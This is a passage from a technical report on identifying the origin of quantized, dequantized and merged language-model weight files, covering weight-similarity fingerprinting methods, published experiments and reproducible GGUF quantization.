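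Unrelated gains of similar size will often agree by chance, because BF16 has only 128 possible values between 0.25 and 0.5, or between any number and its double. The analyst should therefore compare the overall share of matches with the share for unrelated models, rather than rely on individual matches. A true copy should match everywhere, unless the reference is in a different 16-bit format. If a developer saved the same 32-bit weights once as FP16 and once as BF16, the gains would differ in their last digits, and the analyst would have to round both to the coarser format before comparing them.

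If the gains don't match after that, the suspect isn't just a quantized copy of the reference, because someone also trained, merged or edited the model in between. A complete match doesn't rule out fine-tuning, since some methods leave the gains unchanged. LoRA, a popular method, usually trains only small additions to selected matrices, so a base model and its LoRA fine-tunes can have identical gains. The analyst then still needs the projection test to tell them apart. If the candidates' gains do differ, an exact match can identify the version without any estimate of rounding error.

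Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads the gains in full but uses them in a similarity score, which is better for finding relatives that have had further training. The exact test is also easy to defeat. Adding a tiny random amount to each gain would leave almost no exact matches and would probably have no visible effect on the model. The gains would still be very similar to the reference, so the model's family would still be identifiable, but its version would be uncertain.

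### Recognising a dequantized copy

A dequantized copy is labeled as 16-bit, but its values still show the rounding. A Q4_K block has only sixteen codes, so its 32 weights can have at most sixteen different values. In an original 16-bit matrix, nearly all 32 would differ. An analyst can count the distinct values in each consecutive group of 32 weights along every row. If no group has more than sixteen, the matrix almost certainly went through a 4-bit format.

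Saving the values in 16 bits doesn't affect the count, because equal numbers round to equal numbers. Reordering the attention rows doesn't affect it either, because each block stays within one row. llama.cpp ensures this by using a k-quant format only if the row length is a multiple of 256.

Counting the distinct values in each block works for Q2_K, whose blocks of 16 weights hold no more than four values, but fails for Q5_K and above, where a block has at least as many codes as weights. For those formats, the analyst has to check whether the values in each block lie on an evenly spaced grid. This is harder for Q8_0, particularly if the copy is in BF16, whose coarse rounding obscures the grid for the larger weights.

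The analyst can use these checks to identify each matrix's format and rebuild the list of tensor types that dequantizing removed from the header. If the value matrices show 6-bit patterns in the first eighth of the layers, the last eighth and every third layer between, and 4-bit patterns elsewhere, the source was probably a Q4_K_M file. The analyst may also be able to recover the codes and scales, and could then compare the copy with published GGUF files.

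Merging the rounded copy with another model usually destroys the pattern because it mixes two sets of values. A light fine-tune might not, since a typical change of 2% is far smaller than the step between 4-bit values. The weights would no longer match the old values exactly, but they would still cluster around them.

Weights may have few distinct values because the developer released them that way, not because a third party degraded the model. The model card *Kimi K2.6 GGUF* on Hugging Face describes a file built to match the official 4-bit release by Moonshot, the model's developer. Any 16-bit copy of such a release would look dequantized even though it contained everything the developer published. The analyst should therefore check the format of the official release before concluding that a better version exists.

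### Files quantized twice

llama-quantize refuses to quantize an already quantized tensor to another format unless the user passes `--allow-requantize`, and Debian's manual page warns that this can severely reduce quality. People do it anyway when a leak has no full-precision version. Hugging Face's *Miqu 1 70b*, one user's collection of files made from the leaked miqu-1-70b, is an example. The leaker had published only Q5_K_M, Q4_K_M and Q2_K files. The user converted the Q5_K_M file to Q8_0, then quantized the result to a range of smaller formats with an imatrix.

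A second rounding adds its own error to that of the first. If the two errors are unrelated, their squares add, so the coarser format contributes most of the total error. Going from Q5_K through Q8_0 to Q4_K gives an estimated cosine of about 0.996 with the original, compared with 0.997 for a direct Q4_K copy. An analyst couldn't detect a second quantization from a difference that small. The projection test should therefore work almost as well on a file quantized twice as on one quantized once.

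Poor quality is not a reliable sign either. The user's new Q2_K file had a perplexity of 4.22 on a standard set of Wikipedia text. The leaker's own Q2_K, which the user believed came straight from 16-bit weights, had 4.31, so the file with the longer history did better. The imatrix probably explains this, but the user computed it from the training portion of the same text collection, which may have made the score misleadingly good.

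The codes are more informative when the second format is finer than the first. A Q8_0 file made from original weights will have close to 32 different codes in most blocks of 32 weights. If no block in a matrix has more than 16 different codes, the weights were previously in a 4-bit format.

When the second format is coarser, the traces are subtler. Suppose the first rounding left values at multiples of 0.03 and the second moves them to multiples of 0.05. Two old values (0.03 and 0.06) round to 0.05 and two (0.09 and 0.12) round to 0.10, but only 0.15 rounds to 0.15. Every third code will therefore be about half as common as its neighbours. In a real file each block has its own pair of scales, so the pattern varies between blocks, and an analyst would have to estimate both scales before looking for it. There seems to be no published test of this on GGUF files.

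Requantizing a GGUF file directly may leave some tensors unchanged, because llama-quantize copies any tensor that is already in the target format. The Q5_K_M and Q4_K_M presets both use Q6_K for the output matrix and, in most architectures, for the same value and feed-forward matrices. If someone converts a Q5_K_M file directly to Q4_K_M, those matrices will be bit-for-bit identical in both files. Such a match links two anonymous files to a common source, but it doesn't prove that one came from the other, since two people who quantized the same original with the same settings could also produce identical matrices, depending on their software and hardware.

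## Experiments that compare quantized copies with candidate parents

Based on the arithmetic of rounding, an analyst with the right reference weights should easily recognise the family of a 4-bit copy. Researchers have published several ways of comparing weights that could test this, but they tested them mostly on full-precision models. The direct evidence comes mainly from two 2026 papers, which together give similarity scores for three quantized copies.

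### Comparing weights position by position

PCS, the simplest method, became a common baseline after Zeng and colleagues published HuRef in 2024. Bin Adil and Aamir credit HuRef with showing that instruction tuning barely changes the direction of a base model's weight vector. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama-2-7b with several models derived from it and two trained independently. PCS was 0.999 for Vicuna-7b, a chat fine-tune, 0.505 for Llemma-7b, a mathematics model, and 0 for the two independently trained models. Heavy further training can therefore reduce PCS far more than 4-bit rounding, which should leave it at about 0.997.

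PCS works only if the same position means the same thing in both models. Anyone can reorder a model's internal positions without changing its answers, as long as they reorder every matrix that uses those positions to match. For example, 2 × 5 + 3 × 7 and 3 × 7 + 2 × 5 both equal 31, but a position-by-position comparison would match the 2 with the 3. When Wang and colleagues reordered Llama-2-7b this way, its PCS with the original fell to 0.386, and when they rescaled pairs of matrices so that the changes cancelled out, it fell to 0.597.

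HuRef addressed this with invariant cosine similarity (ICS). According to *AttnDiff*, the analyst combines the token embeddings (the vectors that represent vocabulary entries) with the projection matrices, standardizes each row of the result, and takes the cosine. Like the sum above, these combinations don't depend on the order of the internal positions. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that HuRef turned the results into images that people could compare by eye.

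Rounding should affect ICS a little more than PCS because a product of two matrices contains the errors of both. If each has an error of 8%, the product's error is roughly 11%, which gives a cosine of about 0.994. But products have an advantage with GGUF files because the converter reorders the rows of the query and key matrices in the same way, so the reordering cancels when an analyst multiplies them.

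AWM, a 2025 method also by Zeng and colleagues, matches the corresponding parts of two models before comparing them. It pairs the layers that match best, then compares how the rows of each attention matrix relate to one another instead of comparing individual weights. Small, scattered rounding errors should change these relationships very little.

### Standard deviations by layer

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) is the HonestAGI paper that accused Huawei of deriving Pangu from an Alibaba model. Its method calculates the standard deviation of the weights in each attention matrix. Across the layers, these values form four curves, for the query, key, value and output matrices. The method rescales each curve to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then correlates it with the corresponding curve from another model. If one model has fewer layers, the analyst stretches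 its curves by interpolation.

Rounding should barely change these curves. A Q4_K matrix with an 8% error has a standard deviation about 0.3% lower than the original's. If every layer uses the same format, the whole curve shrinks by about the same fraction, and the rescaling removes the change. A Q4_K_M file stores the value matrices of some layers in Q6_K, which lowers their standard deviations by only 0.02%, so rounding shifts some points on the value curve by about 0.3% relative to others. If the layers' standard deviations typically differ by 10%, the correlation will still be above 0.999.

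Yoon and colleagues didn't test this, because they ran all their experiments on 32-bit values. They also warn that the method may not work on models with fewer than a billion weights, where each standard deviation is a noisier estimate.

### Singular values

A matrix stretches vectors by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values are the sizes of those stretches in descending order. GhostSpec, the method Wang and colleagues propose, compares these lists for two products in each attention layer, query with key and value with output. The products protect against deliberate rescaling. If someone multiplies the value matrix V by an invertible matrix C and the output matrix O by the inverse of C, the model behaves as before, and the product is also unchanged:

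(O C⁻¹)(C V) = O V

The method keeps only the larger singular values, rescales each list to run from 0 to 1, and converts the average squared difference between the two models into a score. An exact copy scores 0.976, the highest possible value, and Wang and colleagues treat scores above 0.85 as evidence of a relationship. Under their formula, a score of 0.85 corresponds to an average squared difference of about 0.002, so a typical singular value can differ by about 4.5% of the range before the score falls to the threshold.

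A rough calculation suggests that 4-bit rounding stays within that margin. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix whose weights have standard deviation *s*, Q4_K adds errors with a standard deviation of about 0.08*s*. If the errors are random, they can move a singular value by at most about 2 × √4,096 × 0.08*s*, or 10*s*. A matrix of pure noise with the same *s* would have singular values up to 128*s*, and trained matrices usually have some larger ones. The largest values therefore move by at most 8%, and normally by much less because the errors don't line up with the matrix's main directions. Values below about 10*s* could change too much to be recognizable.

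Those small singular values may identify a version. Wang and colleagues cite Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, who found that fine-tuning mainly affects directions with small singular values. If so, rounding would obscure the part of the spectrum that distinguishes models in the same family, while preserving the part they share.

GhostSpec achieved an F1 score of 0.987 on 55 pairs of models (F1 accounts for both missed relatives and false matches, and a perfect score is 1). Wang and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised F1 on those same pairs, but the threshold also classified twelve new pairs of other sizes correctly. They describe tests on fine-tuned, pruned, merged, expanded, reordered and rescaled models, but list no category for quantized models. After pruning to 70% zeros and retraining, the score was 0.965. That is encouraging, but pruning and rounding produce different errors.

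### Three levels of relatedness

Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, did test quantized weights. They distinguish three levels of relatedness:

- **Independent origin:** different organisations or training pipelines produced the models, for example Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.
- **Same series:** the models share a design and training pipeline but differ mainly in size, for example Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B.
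- **Shared base:** the models come from the same pretrained weights, for example Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The experiment included 27 pairs of models with independent origins, 10 pairs from the same series and 20 pairs with a shared base. Scores were also computed for a noisy copy of each pair, bringing the total to 114 pairs.

Their first measure, Trace, takes the square root of the sum of squared weights in each matrix and correlates the values across layers. They scored it against HuRef, AWM and the standard-deviation curves, all at full precision:

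| Method | Independent origin | Shared base |
|---|---|---|
| AWM | 0.0003 to 0.008 | 0.997 to 1.000 |
| HuRef | −0.10 to 0.38 | 0.996 to 1.000 |
| Standard-deviation curves | 0.48 to 0.96 | 0.997 to 1.000 |
| Trace | 0.03 to 0.62 | 0.997 to 1.000 |

All four methods identify a shared base, but they differ in how far unrelated models score below related ones. The wider this gap, the more similarity a degraded copy can lose before the result becomes doubtful. The gap is wide for AWM and HuRef but narrow for the standard-deviation curves, on which Llama-2-7b and DeepSeek-LLM-7B scored 0.956 despite having no common ancestor.

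Chen and colleagues' tests also weaken the evidence against Huawei, because five of their 27 unrelated pairs scored higher than the 0.927 that Yoon and colleagues reported for Pangu. The two groups may have implemented the method differently, though. If a matrix's weights average about zero, Trace is the standard deviation multiplied by a constant, which doesn't affect a correlation. Yet for the same pair, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, Chen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.92 for the standard-deviation curves and 0.35 for Trace. Trace includes feed-forward matrices, which Yoon and colleagues leave out of their main score, but that may not explain the whole gap. GhostSpec also placed Pangu closest to the Qwen2.5-14B family, although Wang and colleagues said that confirming a link would need further evidence.

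Trace is less reliable for models in the same series. It ranks a same-series pair above an independent pair 85% of the time, compared with 66% for the standard-deviation curves. Three of the ten same-series scores dropped sharply in the noisy copies, although Chen and colleagues describe the scores as stable under noise. The score for Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B fell from 0.617 to 0.029. Analysts should therefore be cautious about using Trace on a quantized file when their only reference is a different-sized model from the same series.

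### What rounding did to Qwen2.5-7B

Chen and colleagues' second measure, subspace alignment, is meant to distinguish models that share a base. It takes the 256 directions that each matrix stretches most and measures the angles between the two models' sets. The score averages the three worst-aligned directions in the three worst-aligned layers, then averages across the kinds of matrix. A score of 1 means even the worst-aligned directions coincide.

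They rounded Qwen2.5-7B to 8 and 4 bits and compared each copy with the original. The table sets those results beside their scores for models that had further training:

| Model compared with its base | Trace | Subspace alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B at 8 bits | 1.000 | 0.947 |
| Qwen2.5-7B at 4 bits | 1.000 | 0.357 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.998 | 0.823 |
| Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on 5,200 examples | 1.000 | 0.976 |
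| Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on 52,000 examples | 0.998 | 0.889 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.999 | 0.401 |

Trace stayed the same to three decimal places, which agrees with the calculation for the standard-deviation curves. An analyst could recognise the family from either copy.

Subspace alignment did much worse. Rounding to 4 bits changed the score more than Alibaba's own instruction training did. An analyst who got a score of 0.36 from a leaked 4-bit file couldn't tell whether it was a rounded copy of the base or a heavily trained descendant. Even at 8 bits, the score fell within the range of the light fine-tunes.

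The measure is sensitive to rounding because it has a sharp cutoff at 256 directions. The 256th and 257th singular values are usually almost equal, so a small error can swap or mix the corresponding directions. The score is based on the worst-aligned directions, which amplifies the effect. The effect was strongest in the feed-forward matrices, which scored between 0.05 and 0.12 at 4 bits. The key and value matrices hardly changed under this measure, but they hardly changed after further training either, so they are of little use for identifying the version.

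The experiment covered one model and did not identify the quantizing program. Chen and colleagues compared each copy only with its own parent, so their results don't show how a quantized copy would score against a sibling or an unrelated model.

### A scanner that reads quantized files

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, combines several of these methods. It reads 100 to 300 MB of a 7-billion-weight model instead of downloading about 15 GB.

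For each matrix, the tool computes a random seed from a fixed number, the matrix's role (such as query or value) and its layer. The seed selects 32 runs of 16,384 consecutive weights to sample. Since neither the weights nor the tensor's original name affects the choice, the tool samples two models at the same positions if their matrices are the same size. It can therefore compare a GGUF file with a safetensors file even though their tensor names differ.

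Reading a GGUF file takes four steps:

1. The tool works out which blocks contain the weights it wants. In Q4_K, 256 weights take 144 bytes, so a run of 16,384 weights takes 9,216 bytes, plus a little more if the run starts or ends partway through a superblock.
2. It downloads only those blocks.
3. It converts the codes back to ordinary numbers with llama.cpp's own routines and discards the weights it didn't need.
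4. For Llama-type models, it restores the original order of the query and key rows.

The PCS of 0.998 mentioned earlier, between a Q4_K_M copy of Mistral-7B and its 16-bit parent, came from this process. The tool read 149 MB of the 4.4 GB file. The copy's PCS against an unrelated model of the same shape was 0.003. Rounding therefore lowered the score by only about 0.2% of the gap between an identical model and an unrelated one. This result comes from a single file, but the margin is so wide that other 4-bit copies would have to behave very differently to change the conclusion about family.

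The tool compares models using PCS, standard-deviation curves, normalization gains and biases, and the 32 largest singular values of matrices from every fourth layer. A statistical model turns the four average scores into a probability of descent. The tool names a parent if this probability is at least 0.90. If it is between 0.50 and 0.90, the tool reports that the models seem to belong to one family but that the evidence is inconclusive. It reports a tie if two members of a family score almost equally.

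The synthetic data used to build the statistical model included fine-tunes and 16-bit conversions, but the paper doesn't mention low-bit copies. The model's probabilities for quantized files are therefore less certain than the PCS measurement.

### What the benchmark leaves out

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 15 published models whose developers had documented their parents. They scored 13 of them against eight candidate bases. The tool ranked the true parent first in all 13 cases and produced no false positives among 107 unrelated pairs. The lowest probability for a true parent was 0.943, and the highest for an unrelated pair was 0.660. The 0.660 lies inside the inconclusive band between 0.50 and 0.90, although they say that no pair fell into it.

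The "13 out of 13" result covers full-precision fine-tunes, official instruction-tuned releases and similar descendants, but no quantized copies. The benchmark's only quantized model was one of two excluded from the scoring, and the Mistral test was a separate check. The results therefore give no error rate for quantized files.

Each of the 107 unrelated pairs also consisted of models from different families. Bin Adil and Aamir excluded wrong parents from the right family, such as Mistral-7B-v0.3 for a model derived from v0.1, because those models are related. This makes sense for a test of family recognition, but the experiment doesn't test the choice between versions.

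The tool confuses low-bit copies with light fine-tunes in both directions. It labeled Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b, a full-precision fine-tune, as a quantized copy. Fine-tuning had changed the model so little that its PCS with Llama-2-7b was 0.9998, and the two repositories used different 16-bit formats, so the tool classified the difference as a change of number format. It still named the correct parent, but an analyst relying on the label would have concluded that nobody had trained the model further.

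Bin Adil and Aamir suggest replacing the cosine threshold with a test based on the differences between the weights. The projection test described earlier is one such test, but it needs both candidate versions as references.

### Files that a tool can't read

The quantized model left out of the scoring used GPTQ, another popular quantization method. GPTQ files usually pack several 4-bit codes into each stored integer, and modelDNA doesn't unpack them. It returned no verdict on those tensors but still ranked the true parent first using the evidence it could read.

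Difficulty comparing a packed GPTQ file with a candidate parent doesn't mean the similarity has been lost. The file's codes and scales are enough to calculate approximate weights, as they are in GGUF. Bin Adil and Aamir call the difficulty an engineering problem, and the same applies to AWQ, another packed format. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) tests a weight-based method on a set that includes 8-bit and 4-bit GPTQ models, so packing needn't prevent a comparison. An analyst can also run the model instead of comparing its weights. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), Tang, Wu and colleagues track how a model's internal state changes from layer to layer, and the 56 models they plot include GPTQ copies.

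Unpacked GPTQ weights may match the parent less closely than GGUF weights with the same number of bits. GPTQ adjusts the weights it hasn't yet rounded to compensate for earlier rounding errors, which helps preserve the model's answers but can move individual weights further from the parent's values. An analyst should compare a GPTQ suspect with GPTQ copies of known models instead of using the 0.998 from the Mistral test.

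When modelDNA can't calculate one of its four kinds of evidence, it substitutes the average for unrelated models. Bin Adil and Aamir chose this so that missing evidence wouldn't count for or against a match, but in practice it lowers a true copy's probability. The result alone doesn't show whether this has happened, so an analyst should check which measurements the tool made before interpreting a low probability.

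A similar problem arises when two models have different shapes. Wang and colleagues list a PCS of 0, the same as for an unrelated model, for two Sheared-Llama models pruned from Llama-2-7b. The pruned models are smaller, so their weights no longer line up with the parent's. GhostSpec gave them 0.889 and 0.905. Quantization to GGUF doesn't normally change a matrix's shape, so a PCS near 0 on a file of the right shape is more informative, provided the analyst has restored the row order and ruled out deliberate reordering.

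### Below 4 bits

None of these experiments includes a similarity score for a 2-bit copy. Bin Adil and Aamir say their tool can read GGUF files at any precision, but they give a PCS for only one, the Q4_K_M file.

The earlier estimates for Gaussian weights suggest that PCS would still identify the family at 2 bits. The other measures are harder to predict. At Q2_K, the bound on how far rounding can move a singular value rises from 10*s* to about 42*s*, which is a third of the largest singular value in a matrix of pure noise. The standard deviation of each matrix would fall by about 6%, which could distort the curves if a file mixes 2-bit layers with more precise ones. Subspace alignment was already down to 0.357 at 4 bits and would probably fall further at 2 bits.

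An analyst with a 2-bit leak can replace these estimates with measurements by quantizing several known models to the same format and scoring the copies against their parents, their siblings and unrelated models. The scores would show how much similarity a true copy loses at that precision, and whether parents still score far enough above siblings to tell them apart.

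## Rebuilding a quantized file from its suspected source

With a similarity score, the analyst has to judge how much of the difference rounding could have caused. An analyst who holds the suspected original can avoid that judgement by re-derivation, which has four steps:

1. Convert the suspected source to a full-precision GGUF file, if it is still in safetensors.
2. Quantize that file with the settings that produced the suspect file.
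3. Calculate a hash of each tensor's data in both files.
4. Count the tensors whose hashes agree.

The analyst hashes the tensors separately because the headers may differ even if the weights don't, for example in the recorded path to the imatrix file.

The evidence on how well this works comes from Liu and Tsai, who studied whether users can check that a third party quantized a model honestly. They didn't study leaks, so any conclusion about a leaked file is an inference from their results.

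### What the analyst has to match

| Input | Where an analyst might find it | Effect of a wrong value in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Full-precision weights | The developer, or a public release | Not tested |
| Recipe (the number format of each tensor) | The suspect file's header | 75 to 100 tensors differed in each Qwen3.5 model |
| Imatrix | Whoever quantized the file, if they published it | 141 of 335 tensors changed |
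| llama.cpp release | Sometimes the model card | Not tested separately |
| Processor type | Trial and error | One tensor differed in two Q8_0 files |
| Compiler's floating-point setting | Trial and error | 142 of 335 tensors differed |

An analyst can copy the quantization recipe from the tensor types listed in the suspect file's header. The file's label isn't enough, since some publishers use their own mixtures of types. The newsletter The Kaitchup describes two tools for making such mixtures, Unsloth Dynamic and AutoScheme.

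Two unrelated models can have the same quantization recipe, so a matching recipe isn't evidence of a common source. For example, gguf-clone (PyPI, *Create optimized quants by using similar GGUFs as templates*) copies the settings of one GGUF file when it quantizes another model.

### What the trial reproduced

The main trial covered four models from one publisher, bartowski: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and three sizes of Qwen3.5. For each model, bartowski had released a full-precision GGUF file, an imatrix, and Q4_K_M and Q8_0 versions, and had named the llama.cpp release on the model card. Liu and Tsai call these best cases because most publishers disclose less.

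They first used only the information on the card, with the standard preset. Then they copied the recipe from the published file, and finally they changed the compiler's floating-point setting. They ran the test on arm64, the processor type in current Macs, and on x86, the type that Intel and AMD make. The table gives the number of tensors that matched exactly:

| Published file | Tensors | arm64, card only | arm64, with recipe | arm64, with recipe and setting | x86, with recipe |
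|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B and 2B, Q4_K_M | 335 each | 140 | 193 | 335 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Q4_K_M | 441 | 184 | 252 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B and 2B, Q8_0 | 335 each | 298 | 334 | 334 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Q8_0 | 441 | 393 | 441 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q8_0 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q4_K_M | 339 | 141 | 141 | 141 | 170 |

Rebuilding from the card alone reproduced none of the four Q4_K_M files on either processor, but x86 did better than arm64, with 260 matching tensors for the 0.8B model. With the recipe and the setting, seven of the eight files matched completely on x86 and five on arm64.

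The recipe made as much difference in other formats. The publisher offers the 0.8B model in 23 formats. On x86, Liu and Tsai reproduced all 23 when they used the recipe and none when they used only the format's name. For IBM's granite-4.2-3b, using the recipe raised the number of matching tensors in the Q4_K_M file from 263 to all 363.

The two Q8_0 files that failed on arm64 each had one mismatched tensor, which contained all-zero blocks. The two processor types store different codes for such a block, but both decode to the same weights. An analyst should therefore compare a tensor's decoded values before treating a different hash as a real difference.

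Liu and Tsai could not reproduce the Q4_K_M file of Qwen2.5-7B. They tried six configurations, and the best matched 170 tensors. The file's llama.cpp release, b3772, compiles the quantizing code for the processor that builds it, so the output can depend on which instructions that processor supports. They also rebuilt a smaller Qwen2.5 model from the same release in four ways and got three different files, none of which matched the published one. In both cases they had the correct weights, imatrix and release.

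### Why the compiler setting changes the weights

The setting controls floating-point contraction. A computer rounds the result of every arithmetic operation. To work out a × b + c, a program normally rounds the product, adds c and rounds again. Many processors can also do both operations in one step, called a fused multiply-add, and round only at the end. Contraction means that the compiler replaces the two steps with the single one. For example, take 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 on a machine that keeps three significant digits:

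- **Separate steps:** 1.23 × 4.56 = 5.6088, which rounds to 5.61, and 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01.
- **Fused:** 5.6088 − 5.60 = 0.0088.

Real computers keep more digits, so the difference is much smaller. But when the quantizing program searches for a block's scale, it compares total errors that it calculates by adding up products. If two scales have nearly equal errors, a difference in the last digit can change which one the program keeps, and some of the block's weights may then get different codes. Q8_0 files mostly avoid this because the program sets their scales without a search.

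On arm64, the clang compiler fuses the operations by default, while recent llama.cpp releases compile the quantizing code for x86 without fused instructions. The default can also change between compiler versions. Apple's clang began fusing by default in version 14, according to 3GPP's *Resolve #883 "Compiler floating-point operation optimizations causing non-BE behaviour"*, a change to the code of a speech codec. The codec's programmers noticed because their output was no longer bit-exact, and they turned fusing off with the same compiler flag that Liu and Tsai used.

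Contraction affects few weights, 0.22% of them in a Q4_K_M copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. But a large matrix has hundreds of thousands of blocks, and a difference in any one of them changes the hash of the whole tensor. This explains how such a small effect could leave 142 of the 335 tensors in a Qwen3.5 file unmatched.

These differences are not due to chance. Liu and Tsai ran each of 16 configurations ten times on the same machine with the same program, and each configuration produced the same hash every time.

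### Why the imatrix has to be the original

Liu and Tsai also tried to recompute an imatrix. They ran Qwen3.5-0.8B on the sample text that its model card links to, using the release the card names. The new imatrix had the same 186 entries and token counts as the published one, but the importance values differed in every entry. The median difference was about 5 parts in 100,000.

Turning contraction off didn't change the arm64 result, so fused operations weren't the cause. The order of addition is a likelier explanation, because an imatrix contains sums over thousands of words of text, and rounding makes a sum depend on its order. With four significant digits, 1000 + 0.4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1000 + 0.8 rounds to 1001. Processors divide long sums in different ways, and the arm64 and x86 results also differed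 from each other. Liu and Tsai suspect that the publisher's imatrix was made with a summing method they hadn't tried. It may have been computed on a graphics processor, but they didn't test any.

Even these tiny differences changed 141 of the 335 tensors when Liu and Tsai requantized the model with their own imatrix and kept everything else correct. An analyst therefore needs the original imatrix, which a leaked file doesn't include. The examples in Debian's documentation for llama-quantize supply the imatrix as a separate file. If the leaked file's header still lists the imatrix's location, that could help the analyst find a published copy. Files made without an imatrix don't have this problem.

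### Attempts to make quantization reproducible

Pull request 25353, submitted to llama.cpp in July 2026, would turn off contraction in the quantizing code on every machine. It was still awaiting a decision in September. Liu and Tsai quantized one model to four formats with contraction off, and the arm64 and x86 files were identical in each format. Perplexity was 10.750 with contraction off and 10.744 with it on, a difference in quality too small to measure reliably.

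The same GitHub account publishes ggufpacker, which packages the inputs of a quantization and confirms on several machines that they produce the same file. It can certify files made with the fix. Among files made without the fix, the Q8_0 versions are exact, but most k-quants need a correction, and ggufpacker can't certify those.

ggufpacker is useful for publishers who want others to check their work, but a leaker has no reason to package the inputs. The proposed default would help an analyst more, because it would reduce the number of builds to try. In the meantime, a build with contraction off is a sensible first attempt. In Liu and Tsai's test of a recent release, it produced the same files as a default x86 build. A default arm64 build would be the next to try.

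### What a match would show about a leak

A match on every tensor is close to conclusive evidence that the suspect file came from the reference weights. Unlike cosine similarity, an exact match can also identify the version. In the earlier example, a fine-tune that changes the weights by 2% leaves about 93% of the 4-bit codes unchanged. The chance that all 32 codes in a block stay the same is then 0.93³², or about 10%. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 524,288 blocks, so the chance that all of them match is effectively zero. For the same reason, trying hundreds of settings doesn't weaken the evidence from a full match.

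The match must cover all the tensors, however, because a LoRA fine-tune can share many matrices with its base.

The analyst also has to know that the reference existed before the leak, since someone could dequantize a leaked Q8_0 file to 32 bits and present the result as the original. Quantizing that copy again should reproduce the leaked file, because the largest weight in each block, and therefore the scale, stays the same. The grid check for dequantized copies would detect this.

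A partial match needs a different measure from the number of matching tensors. Liu and Tsai counted the weights that differed by more than a tenth of their matrix's standard deviation. The table gives their results for 4-bit copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with a calculated figure for the 2% fine-tune:

| Files compared | Weights that differ by this much |
|---|---|
| arm64 builds with contraction on and off | 0.018% |
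| The same builds, using an imatrix | 0.034% |
| x86 build tuned to its own processor, against a contraction-off build | 0.13% to 0.19% |
| Published file, against a rebuild that didn't match it | 0.13% |
| Quantized fine-tune, against its quantized base (calculated) | About 7% |

By this estimate, an ordinary fine-tune would be easy to distinguish from a rebuild in the wrong environment. The two would be confused only if the fine-tune changed the weights by as little as about 0.05%. An analyst could therefore identify the version from a near match, but nobody appears to have tested this on a leaked file or on a pair of sibling models.

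The measured figures also come from one small model. Liu and Tsai found that contraction changed a larger share of bytes in larger models, over a range of 1.5 billion to 14 billion weights. They didn't measure how far the weights move if the analyst uses an unrelated imatrix, which could affect many more blocks. An analyst who doesn't have the original imatrix should quantize a known model with several different ones and use those copies to set the expected range.

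A failed match is weak evidence against a suspected source when the environment is unknown, as the Qwen2.5-7B file shows. The miqu-1-70b files are older and may be at least as hard to reproduce. A failed match is stronger evidence if the analyst can first reproduce other files by the same quantizer from the same period.

Anyone can run the test if the suspected source is a public model, but testing a closed model requires the developer's cooperation. llama.cpp can quantize on a CPU, so a developer could test many of its internal checkpoints without GPUs.

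The developer can't prove the result to outsiders by publishing the matching hashes, because anyone who has the leaked file can calculate them. A neutral examiner would need to run the test on the developer's weights. If the developer had published a signed hash of those weights before the leak, the examiner could also confirm that nobody had made them afterwards to match the leaked file.

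## Merged models and how far their parents can be recovered

Re-derivation and the projection test both start from a single suspected source. A merged model has at least two, and an analyst needs all of them and their mixing proportions to rebuild it. Most people merge fine-tunes of one base model, so the result still resembles that base and its family is easy to recognise. Identifying the fine-tunes and their proportions is harder.

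### How the common methods combine weights

mergekit works from a short recipe. According to *LLMTailor* (2026), a paper on a tool that borrows its recipe format, the program loads the source models, matches their tensors by name and applies whichever method the user has chosen. In the formulas below, B is the base, W₁ and W₂ are the parents, and Δ₁ = W₁ − B and Δ₂ = W₂ − B are the changes that fine-tuning made.

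| Method | Merged weights | Effect on a parent's change |
|---|---|---|
| Linear average | λ₁W₁ + λ₂W₂, with λ₁ + λ₂ = 1 | Shrinks to the parent's share |
| SLERP | [sin((1 − t)θ) W₁ + sin(tθ) W₂] / sin θ | Almost the same as a linear average |
| Task arithmetic | B + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ | Shrinks or grows by the multiplier γ |
| TIES | B + the average of the changes that agree in sign | Disappears from some weights |
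| DARE | B + the weighted changes, after dropping some at random | Disappears at random and grows elsewhere |
| Layer stacking | Each layer comes from one parent | Survives whole in copied layers |

A linear average also equals B + λ₁Δ₁ + λ₂Δ₂, the form that the technical report *THaLLE-ThaiLLM* (2026) uses. A parent with a share of 0.3 therefore leaves 30% of its change in the merge. Task arithmetic has the same form, but *EverTracer* (2025) defines it without requiring the multipliers to add up to 1, so a user could keep 80% of both parents' changes.

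SLERP, or spherical linear interpolation, follows an arc between the parents instead of a straight line. Fine-tunes of the same base are so nearly parallel that the arc and the line almost coincide. When the cosine of the angle between two parents is 0.99, an equal SLERP multiplies each by 0.501 instead of 0.5.

TIES is designed to keep the parents' changes from cancelling out. It discards the smallest changes, finds whether the positive or negative changes to each weight are larger in total, and averages only the changes with that sign. If three parents changed a weight by +0.03, +0.01 and −0.02, the total is positive, so the merge uses the average of the first two, +0.02, and the third parent leaves no trace in that weight.

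DARE keeps each weight change with a fixed probability, called the density, and divides the changes it keeps by that probability. This preserves the average change but adds noise to individual weights. At a density of 0.6, the noise vector is about 82% as long as the vector of original changes.

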